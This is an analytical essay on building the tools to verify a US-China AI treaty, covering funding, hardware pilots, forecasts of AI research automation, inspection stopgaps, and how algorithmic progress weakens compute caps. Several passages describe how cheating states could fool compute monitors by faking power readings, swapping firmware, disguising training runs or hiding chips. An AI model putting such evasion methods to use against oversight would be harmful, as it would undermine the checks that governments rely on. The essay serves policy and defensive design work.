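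Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI under human control. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though it appeared in no written statement after the talks. None of these accounts mentions a way to check such promises. A promise about military decisions would be unusually hard to check, since inspectors would have to see inside command systems that both countries keep secret.

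The Institute for Progress wants to use the dialogue to prepare for verification. It suggests that the two governments first develop matching guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. There is some precedent for this, since American and Chinese companies both signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The governments would also discuss which verification technologies they might use and whether to inspect each other or rely on a third party. Each country would then develop its own tools with the other's requirements in mind. This would be less demanding than building equipment together, and easier under American export controls, but each side would still have to examine what the other had built.

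National AI institutes could work on the same questions with less political attention. Several countries have government institutes that test advanced models and cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The Institute for Progress wants this network to work with similar institutes elsewhere, including in China, on common guidelines and verification methods.

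Other countries would have to take part eventually, because American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of compute abroad. The White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, accessed through cloud services. If the United States and China agreed to inspect only the data centers on their own territory, their inspections would not cover the site of that training run. Thailand would have to let inspectors in, and its officials would need to know which chips were there and who was renting them.

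## Who is funding and building verification today

The Institute for Progress estimated in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide are developing the equipment that treaty inspectors would need, though the count depends on who qualifies. The Berkeley workshop on treaty verification drew about 40 people. But more than 100 researchers and engineers came to a broader meeting in May 2026, which also covered ways for AI companies to prove claims to auditors and customers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organization FAR.AI. Many of those attendees presumably work mainly on computer security or cryptography, and could move into treaty verification if someone paid them to.

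Hardly any of the people working on treaty verification seem to be in China. Cankaya reports that the Berkeley participants thought a Chinese community in the field was "essentially nonexistent". China has plenty of engineers with the right skills, but they would need time to learn the field before they could test equipment jointly with Americans.

### Grants so far

Most of the known money comes from philanthropists. In 2024, three funders planned to give $4.1 million to groups working on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are guard processors that would sit beside AI chips. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $2.7 million from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute and $0.4 million from Blake Borgeson. The largest recipients were Earendil, with $1.34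 million for two projects, and Amodo, with $1.23 million. Most of the rest was for TamperSec, a hardware security company, and university researchers. The fund warned that some of the grants might fall through.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, expected to award another $2–10 million through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* in 2025. Longview favored devices that engineers could put into use within one to five years by updating firmware or retrofitting existing chips, and it also offered to pay people to attack such devices. It thinks it is best to design against an opponent that would cheat in secret but fears getting caught. Hardware probably can't stop a state that doesn't mind getting caught.

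Newer funding is either small or not specifically for verification. The organizers of the May workshop offered quick research grants, and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, ran an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organizations in the field. The Institute for Progress was offering $10,000 for winning proposals, along with help finding a team and more money. In July 2026, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a much larger program of $100 million through 2031, but it covers biotechnology and quantum computing as well as AI.

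The British, American and Chinese governments do not appear to have announced any budget specifically for verifying an AI treaty. Britain's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, according to the trade publication Capacity, but it funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, which would not help an inspector find out what another country's chips were running.

The 2024 grants and Longview's call total between $6.1 million and $14.1 million. A rack of 72 top-end AI chips costs more than $3 million, so this would buy at most four racks. A data center with 100,000 chips needs about 1,400 racks, which would cost more than $4 billion, not including the building and its power supply. Even at the top of Longview's range, the two rounds of grants come to about a third of 1 percent of the price of those chips.

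This comparison leaves out what companies and research institutes spend from their own budgets. As a rough check, if each of the 50 people costs $300,000 a year, the whole field costs $15 million a year. Project Vela spent more than ten times that per year on seismology, in today's money.

### Amodo's recomputation pilot

Amodo is using a rack of Nvidia H200s to build a pilot system that combines network taps with DiFR, the method for comparing re-run work with the original. Researchers have mostly tested such tools separately, and a combined system can fail in new ways. For example, the taps might miss some traffic or record too little for a trusted machine to repeat the work. Amodo's description of the pilot, written after the July statement, gives no results.

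Amodo has published a discouraging result on a related tool, the memory wipe. Inspectors could require an operator to erase everything stored in a machine, so that no hidden model or unfinished job survived. One way to prove the erasure is to fill the memory with random data and then answer questions about that data. If the random data fills the whole memory, nothing else can remain.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems, would take about 24 hours because writing to its disks is slow. Skipping the disks and other permanent storage would cut this to about 43 minutes for one tray of the system. If inspectors required a weekly wipe and the chips could do nothing else during it, a full wipe would take 14 percent of their time and the shorter one 0.4 percent. But an operator could hide a model on the disks that the shorter wipe skipped.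 Designers might address this by keeping disks out of the racks and monitoring the cables that connect them to the racks.

### Lucid's adversarial testbed

Lucid Computing, a startup, plans to let outsiders attack its equipment while it is in use. The startup's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid will add its equipment to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100s, that are running the institute's normal work. The system has to check claims about where the chips are, how the operator is using them, and which model they have loaded.

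A small controller starts up before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and signs the power readings. A programmable network card measures and restricts traffic. Another computer inside the cluster compares these signals with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt showing whether they match. That computer does not store the traffic.

The institute decides how to attack the system, and Lucid does not see the plan in advance. The attackers will try to fake power readings, replace firmware, send data by hidden routes and tamper with the hardware. Before testing starts, the two organizations agree on how to publish the results, including the failures. This arrangement should produce more credible evidence than a company's tests of its own product.

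One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computing work from power draw to within 10 percent on standard H100 benchmarks. That would be a good result for a pilot but too imprecise for a strict treaty. In the earlier example of a data center with 10,000 chips, 10 percent of 90 days' capacity is about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times a limit of 10^24. A cheater could make the estimate even less accurate by choosing low-power work.

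Lucid says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It had no test results when it described the project, and it calls scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips an unsolved problem. If every eight-chip server needed its own controller and network card, 100,000 chips would need 12,500 of each, and inspectors would have to confirm that every installation was correct.

Lucid also cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that the algorithms for recomputation were well ahead of the work needed to deploy them. The review rated several parts of that work as not on track, including the security of the trusted servers and checks on whether taps are properly installed. Nobody had started attacking a recomputation system to find its weaknesses. Amodo has little reason to exaggerate the problems with technology it is building itself, although it would benefit from more funding for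 this work.

### The proposed AI Verification Consortium

The Institute for Progress says no organization is responsible for having verification tools ready if governments need them soon. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium that would decide which claims to verify and by when, fund engineering teams and advise diplomats. Industry would lead the consortium together with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that works on AI testing and standards.

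The proposal also gives separate roles to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, which ran Project Vela when the agency was called ARPA, and to the National Science Foundation (NSF). It gives costs for only some of the work.

| Proposed work | Purpose | Cost or funding stated |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware testbeds | Let engineers build, tamper with and break prototypes on current AI chips | Tens of millions of dollars for an ideal cluster |
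| Small prizes | Reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as recognizing disguised training | No total; a similar contest paid out more than $4 million |
| Adversarial contest | Have teams make mock agreements and try to break them unnoticed | Not stated |
| Fully verifiable data center | Show that the tools work together at a reasonable cost | Not stated |
| DARPA program | Build complete prototypes that resist attack | Not stated |
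| NSF program | Pay for the underlying science | Could use part of $1.5 billion already set aside for new research organizations over ten years |

The adversarial contest could be one of the most expensive items. Each team would get a cluster drawing up to about 1 megawatt, enough for roughly 700 H100s with their servers and cooling. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, 700 would cost $22 million, so five teams would need more than $100 million in hardware. The Institute for Progress expects companies to supply much of it.

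The mock agreements would range from a simple one that might allow only inference to a much harder one that might allow reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) only if its purpose was to make the model safer. The Institute for Progress admits that compliance with the harder one may be impossible to verify even in principle. Judges would also examine each design on paper, because a contest would probably not reveal that someone could defeat a system by blackmailing an employee.

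Prizes suit problems in which success is easy to measure, such as speeding up mathematical proofs that a computer ran a particular model. Entrants in ZPrize, an earlier industry-funded competition, made related kinds of proof between 2.3 and 11.3 times faster on average, depending on the category, and 150 times faster in one case. Karvonen and colleagues' figures imply that proving a single AI answer would take 41 days, and even a 150-fold gain would only cut that to about six and a half hours. But *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers have been closing the gap in speed between proofs and models for two years, and that proofs fast enough to keep up with leading models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

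RAND's cost estimates for a highly secure data center are only a rough guide to the price of a verifiable one. Verification equipment can give hackers and disloyal staff new ways in, so the Institute for Progress recommends building highly secure and verifiable data centers as separate facilities.

The consortium could run on donations alone, but the Institute for Progress wants the US government involved because rival AI companies may not cooperate closely without it and engineers need to know what diplomats would want to check. The institute concedes that foreign governments might trust the results less, but thinks speed probably matters more. This seems reasonable for early prototypes. The argument is weaker for equipment that Beijing would have to accept in Chinese data centers, since Chinese engineers might want changes to the basic design.

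### Washington's response since July 2026

By early December 2026, the US government did not appear to have set up the consortium or backed the international project that *Pacing the Frontier* called for. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tests of what American models can do cannot show what a Chinese data center is running.

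In September, President Trump rejected an AI slowdown two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had called for one. In his view, whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation and considered major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

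The July statement had called for the ability to slow down later, which a president could support while opposing a slowdown now. But an administration that sees no need for that ability has little reason to fund it. The dialogue it opened with China that same month is the best sign that its position could change.

Congress has moved further on two of the Institute for Progress's other recommendations, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Neither depends on China's agreement, so they appeal more than verification does to legislators who want the United States to win the AI race.

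In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the government body that would help lead the consortium were informally reporting to a White House office. The body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name. The report raised concerns about the center's independence. The Institute for Progress had wanted CAISI to advise senior officials directly, and closer contact might speed up decisions. But closer contact could also make other countries less willing to accept the center's judgment that a monitor was safe and accurate.

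### What more money could change

Money could fix the shortage of hardware fastest. Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* offers researchers free use of a test site in Sunnyvale, California, if they publish what they learn. But the site has one cabinet, and the program does not guarantee any AI chips. Researchers can practice installing meters there and see how a working data center operates, but they cannot measure the power draw of a large training run. The testbeds that the Institute for Progress proposes would fill much of this gap.

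Tests at full scale would still depend on AI companies. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, one day on 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million, more than all the grants of 2024 combined. A company could lend the chip time, but it would have to interrupt valuable work and let outsiders attach equipment to its machines.

Hiring would take longer. Cankaya wants the field to recruit specialists in programmable chips, optical components and cryptography, as well as people who build hardware for high-speed financial trading. At $300,000 each, 200 more people would cost $60 million a year. A government could afford that, but many of these engineers could earn more elsewhere, and a field of 50 people would struggle to train 200 more at once. American donors would also have trouble creating a Chinese verification community, because Chinese institutions might suspect their motives.

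The lack of customers affects some tools more than others. Proving which version of a model is running has a commercial use, because a customer may want to know that it is the version outside experts tested. AI companies also want to detect tampering by their own staff, and Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties each answer to a particular model. For tools that only a treaty would require, governments or donors would have to keep paying for years without knowing whether anyone would use them.

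Engineers need to know what to verify, and more money alone won't settle that. Lucid and Amodo have both asked for guidance, but only governments can say which rules they might accept. Engineers can start with a likely rule, and Lucid has made its testbed adaptable in case the first choices are wrong. The US government could reduce the guesswork at almost no cost by publishing a short list of rules it would consider, without promising to agree to any.

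## Whether the tools can be ready before transformative AI

More money would help only if engineers could turn it into working tools before governments needed them. Governments may need them once AI research is largely automated, since transformative AI might follow soon after. Forecasts of when that automation will happen range from 2027 to the 2030s and beyond, while estimates of how long the tools will take to build range from a few months to five years.

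### How long the tools will take

The most detailed estimates come from Scher and Thiergart (November 2024), who drew on earlier research and conversations with experts. They thought the vast majority of verification methods would need years of research. The main exception was physical inspection, because inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments agreed.

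An appendix to Scher and Thiergart's report lists the work that has to begin well before a treaty. Adding a guard processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure to existing servers would take one to three years. New chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time to replace enough of the old ones. Chips that can run models but are impractical for training them would take at least two years to develop, plus more time for mass production. Scher and Thiergart gave no figure for a data center that both governments trust to re-run work, but thought it might take years of collaboration.

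Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed a hard case when they made their five-year estimate in July 2025. In that case, developers could spread training over many small sites, algorithms might improve rapidly, and a treaty might cover even military and intelligence uses of AI. States might be able to verify a less ambitious treaty sooner.

Some estimates from 2026 are shorter. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the monitoring technology for Plan A, the US-China deal proposed by Daniel Kokotajlo's team, would take one to two years, but its author is sympathetic to the work and had recommended grants to organizations building that technology. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya aims for a retrofit that governments could deploy in weeks or months, using existing kinds of parts and guards to prevent tampering. That deployment time is a design requirement,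 not a forecast based on tests, and he published the draft partly so that specialists would correct it.

In a comment on the online version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one reader argued that re-running work is a much bigger task than the draft implies, because an exact match requires every piece of software to behave identically every time, and any update could break this. DeepSeek's software shows that one company can do it for one model. Requiring it for all the training in a country's data centers would be far harder, so inspectors may have to rely on methods like DiFR that tolerate small differences.

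The table gives the date each estimate implied if serious work had begun when it was published.

| Estimate | Tool | Lead time | Implied date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Inspectors and cameras | Almost none | At once | Available, but not tried under an AI treaty |
| Same | Programs that recognize training | Under 2 years | By late 2026 | Prototypes work on undisguised training |
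| Same | Guard processor added to existing servers | 1–3 years | Late 2025 to late 2027 | Donors backed work in 2024; not yet in use |
| Same | New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years | Late 2026 to late 2029 | A new silicon feature would ship in 2029 at the earliest |
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Full system for data centers | A few years, at most about 5 | About 2028 to 2030 | The field is still tiny |
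| Astral Codex Ten, July 2026 | Monitoring for Plan A | 1–2 years | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Pilots on a few servers |

Research on recognizing training has come closest to meeting its target date, but the prototypes have trouble with disguised training, and nobody has shown that they work across a real data center. Location checks have also advanced faster than most tools, but they are not yet secure enough for a treaty.

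Early in 2026, a chipmaker that already knew which hardware verification features to build might have included them in the first chips of the 2028 generation, but by December it was probably too late.

Much of the rest has made little progress. MIRI's *Summary*, its 2026 account of the report Scher and Thiergart produced there, still described inspections as the method available almost immediately and better tamper-proofing as something engineers had yet to develop. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorted 20 mechanisms by feasibility and found a similar gap. Governments could already use power monitoring, trade data and physical inspection, but the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips that measure computing and proofs of what a training run did, were still in research and development.

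These delays are only weak evidence that the engineering is harder than people thought, because the estimates assumed an effort that nobody made. Amodo dates the field to a paper that researchers from companies and universities published in spring 2020. More than six years later, Amodo's own pilot uses a single rack. If the five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues had in mind began in January 2027, they would end in January 2032.

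A usable retrofit could be ready sooner than a full system. If governments funded one properly from early 2027, mid-2029 would be a reasonable target. That allows two and a half years, which is toward the long end of Scher and Thiergart's range for a guard processor and longer than Astral Codex Ten's estimate.

### When AI may automate its own development

OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. They know more about their unreleased models than outsiders do, but they are also describing a goal their companies are trying to reach, and they benefit if investors believe them.

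METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a later date. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, assumed that AI could do 25 to 50 percent of AI research tasks in January 2026 and that AI software was becoming five times as efficient each year. In his median forecast, AI does more than 99 percent of the tasks by 2032. Some of his assumptions are deliberately conservative, such as that AI never automates every task and people remain the bottleneck on the rest. He spent only about 15 hours on the work and puts little weight on the exact date, but he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

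Governments might need limits well before AI does 99 percent of the work. At 90 percent, human researchers could already put ten times as much labor into each remaining task. With values in the middle of Kwa's ranges, going from 50 to 73 percent takes about a 17-fold increase in effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by software efficiency. Effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year. If that rate stayed constant, AI would be doing 90 percent of the tasks around the start of 2029 and 99 percent in the second half of 2031.

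Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, has changed its forecasts quickly. Its model focuses on an earlier milestone, when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In Plan A, as Gan explains, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029, which would be about two years too late if the title is right.

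Other forecasts give much later dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that broadly matches human abilities, was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Prediction markets put the chance at 50 percent by 2030. The survey deserves less weight because it is three years old and the answers varied greatly with the wording of the questions. Recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher wrote that her forecasts for AI progress in software engineering in 2026 looked far too conservative after a few weeks.

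Automation might also matter less than these dates suggest. The Institute for Progress points out that fully automated research might only keep AI improving at its current rate, and that a shortage of data could slow progress. In August 2026, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speedup. But METR later found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though this estimate is very uncertain. If progress speeds up only gradually, governments might have several years between the first clear signs of automation and a serious need for a treaty.

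### What a two-year delay costs

An example shows how the two sets of forecasts combine. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that governments will need verification at the end of 2027, a 35 percent chance at the end of 2029, and a 40 percent chance at the end of 2032. Tools ready in mid-2029 would be in time for the two later dates, so the chance of success is 75 percent. A two-year delay, to mid-2031, would cut it to 40 percent.

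Having the tools in time is worth $1 billion on average, using the earlier figures of a 10 percent chance of a political window and a $10 billion value for a deal that needs them. The delay would cost 35 percent of that, or $350 million, which is more than the program's $300 million budget. If the 35 percent chance were spread evenly over 2028 and 2029 instead of falling on one date, each month of delay in those years would cost about $15 million.

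The readiness date is uncertain too. If engineers were equally likely to finish in mid-2029 or mid-2031, the tools would have a 57.5 percent chance of being ready before transformative AI. Funders could raise that chance by starting sooner, or by paying for two designs at once so that the failure of one would not delay the tools by two years.

The case for the program is weaker for someone who expects automated research very soon. Suppose the chances that it arrives are 70 percent for 2027, 20 percent for 2029 and 10 percent for 2032. Tools finished in mid-2029 would be in time in only 30 percent of cases, so they would be worth $300 million on average, which just covers their cost. If they took until mid-2031, they would be in time in 10 percent of cases, and the program would lose $200 million on average. Someone with this forecast might reasonably spend the money instead on protecting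 AI models from theft or on domestic rules that governments could enforce in 2027.

This conclusion depends on the assumptions that governments cannot make a deal until the tools are finished and that people will build the tools no faster than they could today.

### Starting with intrusive inspections

Governments could begin with inspectors and gradually replace them with equipment. Scher and Thiergart say that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system in which governments would put every AI chip covered by the treaty in a monitored building, with ongoing access for inspectors and tamper-proof cameras trained on the machines. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. As a last resort, the operator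 could cut power to the whole building.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough to prevent violations at known sites, but they considered only technical feasibility. Politically, a government with only crude tools must accept either a high degree of exposure if the machines keep running or a high economic cost if they are switched off.

It would also need many more people. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock at each of 200 sites would take about 2,200 people, each working 40 hours a week for 40 weeks a year. The quarterly visits in the earlier example would take about 160. Governments could train guards to watch doors and check power switches fairly quickly, but people who can tell whether an operator is lying about a computing job are much scarcer.

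Hidden chips would be a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, which used public records and satellite images to identify data centers holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch searched only for the largest sites, so intelligence agencies could find more. Satellites can reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, but they might miss smaller ones. At the rate of useful work in the earlier examples, 10,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is less than a third of the old American reporting threshold but about 30 times a treaty limit of 10^24.

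Kokotajlo's team is more optimistic and thinks customer records and other evidence would let governments locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team calculates that a country secretly training AI on the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, inspectors could miss many chips during a two-year stopgap without endangering the other side. The calculation depends heavily on how much computing power dangerous AI will need.

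Inspectors at data centers would also have trouble verifying a ban on certain kinds of research. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes banning AI research as well as large training runs, because better algorithms can make up for fewer chips. He calls verifying the research ban a weak point of his plan.

Crude inspections could therefore sustain a simple deal, such as switching off a large share of each side's chips or stopping large training runs at known sites. They would be poorly suited to the targeted pacing that the Institute for Progress wants. A stopgap is most plausible after a severe shock, when governments are frightened enough to accept the losses.

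### Buying time with a slowdown

If governments needed verification at the end of 2027 and the tools were due in mid-2029, a slowdown would have to last about 18 months. The United States might try to cover that period by slowing down alone. In Gan's example, the leading country is six months ahead, and 81 percent of its rival's initial progress comes from learning from the leader. If the leader stopped, the rival would lose most of that help and need about 12 months to catch up. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo similarly argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. But a 12-month pause would still be about six months too short, and an American government would probably want to restart well before its lead had disappeared.

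A pause by both countries could last longer. In Gan's baseline it lasts about 19 months, which is just long enough. If both sides also did matched safety research that could be verified, cooperating would be more valuable and the pause would last about 25 months. But doubling the cost of monitoring rules out a deal in Gan's example, and intrusive inspections could easily cost twice as much as the equipment they replace.

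The countries' relative computing power also matters. If the second country were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A stopgap will be harder to arrange if China closes the gap in chips before the crisis.

A badly designed slowdown could leave everyone worse off. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that governments might use up their political support for a pause, give away a lead, or let companies accumulate chips that would make later progress faster and more dangerous. Computing power has recently doubled every nine months, and at that rate the world would have four times as much by the end of an 18-month pause. The essay still concludes that a naive slowdown would probably be better than none.

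Suppose a stopgap can last 18 months and has a 50 percent chance of holding for that long. The next table adds this stopgap to the original example.

| Tools ready | Chance of being in time without a stopgap | Chance with a stopgap |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2029 | 75% | 87.5% |
| Mid-2031 | 40% | 57.5% |

A stopgap improves the odds in both rows, but a two-year delay still lowers them by 30 percentage points, compared with 35 without a stopgap. If the tools were due in mid-2031, a deal made at the end of 2027 would have to rely on crude inspections for three and a half years. Governments are also more likely to accept intrusive inspections if they can see that something less intrusive is coming. The possibility of a stopgap therefore strengthens the case for early work on the tools, even for people who expect a crisis soon.

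### Using AI to speed up the engineering

AI could shorten the lead time. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to require years of expert labor. For example, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

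Verification tools need software of this kind. Cankaya proposes that each government trust only software that it wrote itself or can mathematically prove behaves as intended. If American and Chinese inspectors could check the proofs on their own computers, they could use the same program without trusting its author. The proofs for the 123 libraries are narrower. One set, for example, shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a fixed size. A treaty would need proofs that a monitor reports violations correctly and reveals nothing else, and people would first have to agree on exactly what those requirements mean.

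AI can also help with research that has no fixed procedure. The Institute for Progress describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the researchers by 23 percent. A field of about 50 people could gain a lot from using such models to simulate disguised training runs, write software for network taps, and look for flaws in published designs.

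But much of the remaining work is physical or political. A proof about a program provides little evidence about whether someone has altered the chip that runs it. Cankaya would distrust every foreign-made chip even after inspecting it, and his design still needs guards, cameras and wiring inspections. Factories have to make the equipment, technicians have to install it, and both governments have to test it.

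Suppose a verification program takes 30 months, with 12 for software and analysis and 18 for manufacturing, installation and joint testing. If AI did the software and analysis ten times as fast, the program would take 19.2 months, about a third less. AI research might speed up more. If dangerous AI were 36 months away and two-thirds of the remaining work could also go ten times as fast, dangerous AI would arrive in 14.4 months. The tools would have been ready six months before dangerous AI without AI's help, but would be ready almost five months after it if AI sped up both verification and AI research.

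AI would help cheats too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that verification research could guide evaders. Cankaya notes that a state could build a copy of the monitoring system and practice attacks on it in secret. AI could try many more attacks on the copy than human engineers could, and could design training runs that look like permitted work. AI is also likely to make training more efficient, so a cheat would need fewer hidden chips.

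The defenders have some advantages. A state cheating in secret has to get past every layer of checks each time, and a single failure could expose it. A mathematical proof that software is correct rules out every attack within the proof's assumptions, so a more capable attacker has to look for a weakness elsewhere, in the hardware or the people who guard it. AI assistance is therefore likely to help the defense most with software that engineers can prove correct, and least with disguised workloads and physical tampering.

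AI can give verification an advantage only if the people building the tools use it early. Existing models can write and check much of the software, but companies probably won't use scarce computing power on tools that have no customers. Governments or donors could pay for that computing now and order the hardware for joint tests at the same time, because developing software faster won't make the hardware arrive sooner.

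## Whether tools built now will fit future AI development

A monitor finished on schedule may still not suit the way AI is developed by then. For example, a government might build a weighing station to catch smugglers' trucks. The station stops helping if the smugglers find a road around it, because officials can no longer observe them. It also stops helping if they switch from heavy goods to diamonds, because weight is then no longer a sign of smuggling, even though the scales still weigh every truck correctly.

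A limit on training size works only if inspectors can see every group of chips large enough to break it, and if models trained below it are safe. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. If someone found a way to fool their chip monitors, Barnett thinks governments could recover, for example by inspecting more closely or switching chips off. But he rates the spread of better algorithms as almost impossible to reverse.

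The table gives rough judgments of how five likely changes would affect seven tools. Many of these tools are unfinished, so "Works" means only that the change would do the tool little harm.

| Tool | More reinforcement learning and inference | Training spread over many sites | Better algorithms | New chip types | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Works | Works | Works, but small groups of chips start to matter | Needs new definitions | Works |
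| Satellite search | Works | Harder to observe | Harder to observe | Harder to observe | Harder to observe |
| Network taps and recomputation | Works, with more to re-run | Works at declared sites | Works | Needs matching trusted chips | Works, if someone can judge the content |
| Power sensors that recognize training | Harder to observe | Needs retesting | Needs retesting | Needs retesting | Wrong target |
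| Limits on links between chips | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Needs new limits | Wrong target |
| Cap on training size | Wrong target | Needs totals across sites | Wrong target | Works | Wrong target |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Works | Works | Works | Works | Harder to observe |

### How better algorithms wear down a limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years (10^26 ÷ 3²). A treaty that capped training runs at 5 × 10^25 operations would prohibit training that model today, but developers could train an equally capable one under the cap in about eight months.

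The usual estimate was long that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed to reach a given AI capability threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that all put the rate at roughly three- to fourfold. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2- and 50-fold. The range is wide partly because companies often don't reveal how much computing they used.

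The next table applies these rates to the model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. Training it in 90 days would currently take about 32,000 chips, at the rate of useful work in the earlier examples.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Operations needed in two years | Chips for a 90-day run in two years | Time until 10^24 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,000 | 6.6 years |
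| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 320 | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10^22 | 13 | 1.2 years |

Even in the slowest case, the run would soon need fewer than 10,000 chips, and satellite searches become unreliable below that number. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that analysts recognize AI data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. One program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level.

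Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden sites will be the first method to fail as violations require less computing. Tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring those in known buildings should remain useful for longer, because neither depends on a site being large.

A treaty might slow algorithmic progress. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested the main innovations in small experiments and could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year at most. Much of the remaining gain seems to come from a few innovations that help more in larger training runs. A treaty that stopped runs from growing would also stop that part of the progress.

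This evidence is suggestive but thin. As Epoch AI notes, the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch also thinks much of the recent progress came from better training data, which a cap on computing would not prevent. Such data can come from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. An early example kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the computing. If a treaty let companies keep running their best models, companies could use those models' answers to train smaller ones within the limit.

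*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit large training runs and, to protect those limits, restrict research into algorithms. The paper treats sudden breakthroughs as an even greater concern than steady progress. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given level of performance 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at a threefold annual rate. Inspectors would have little warning of another such jump.

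### Reinforcement learning and inference

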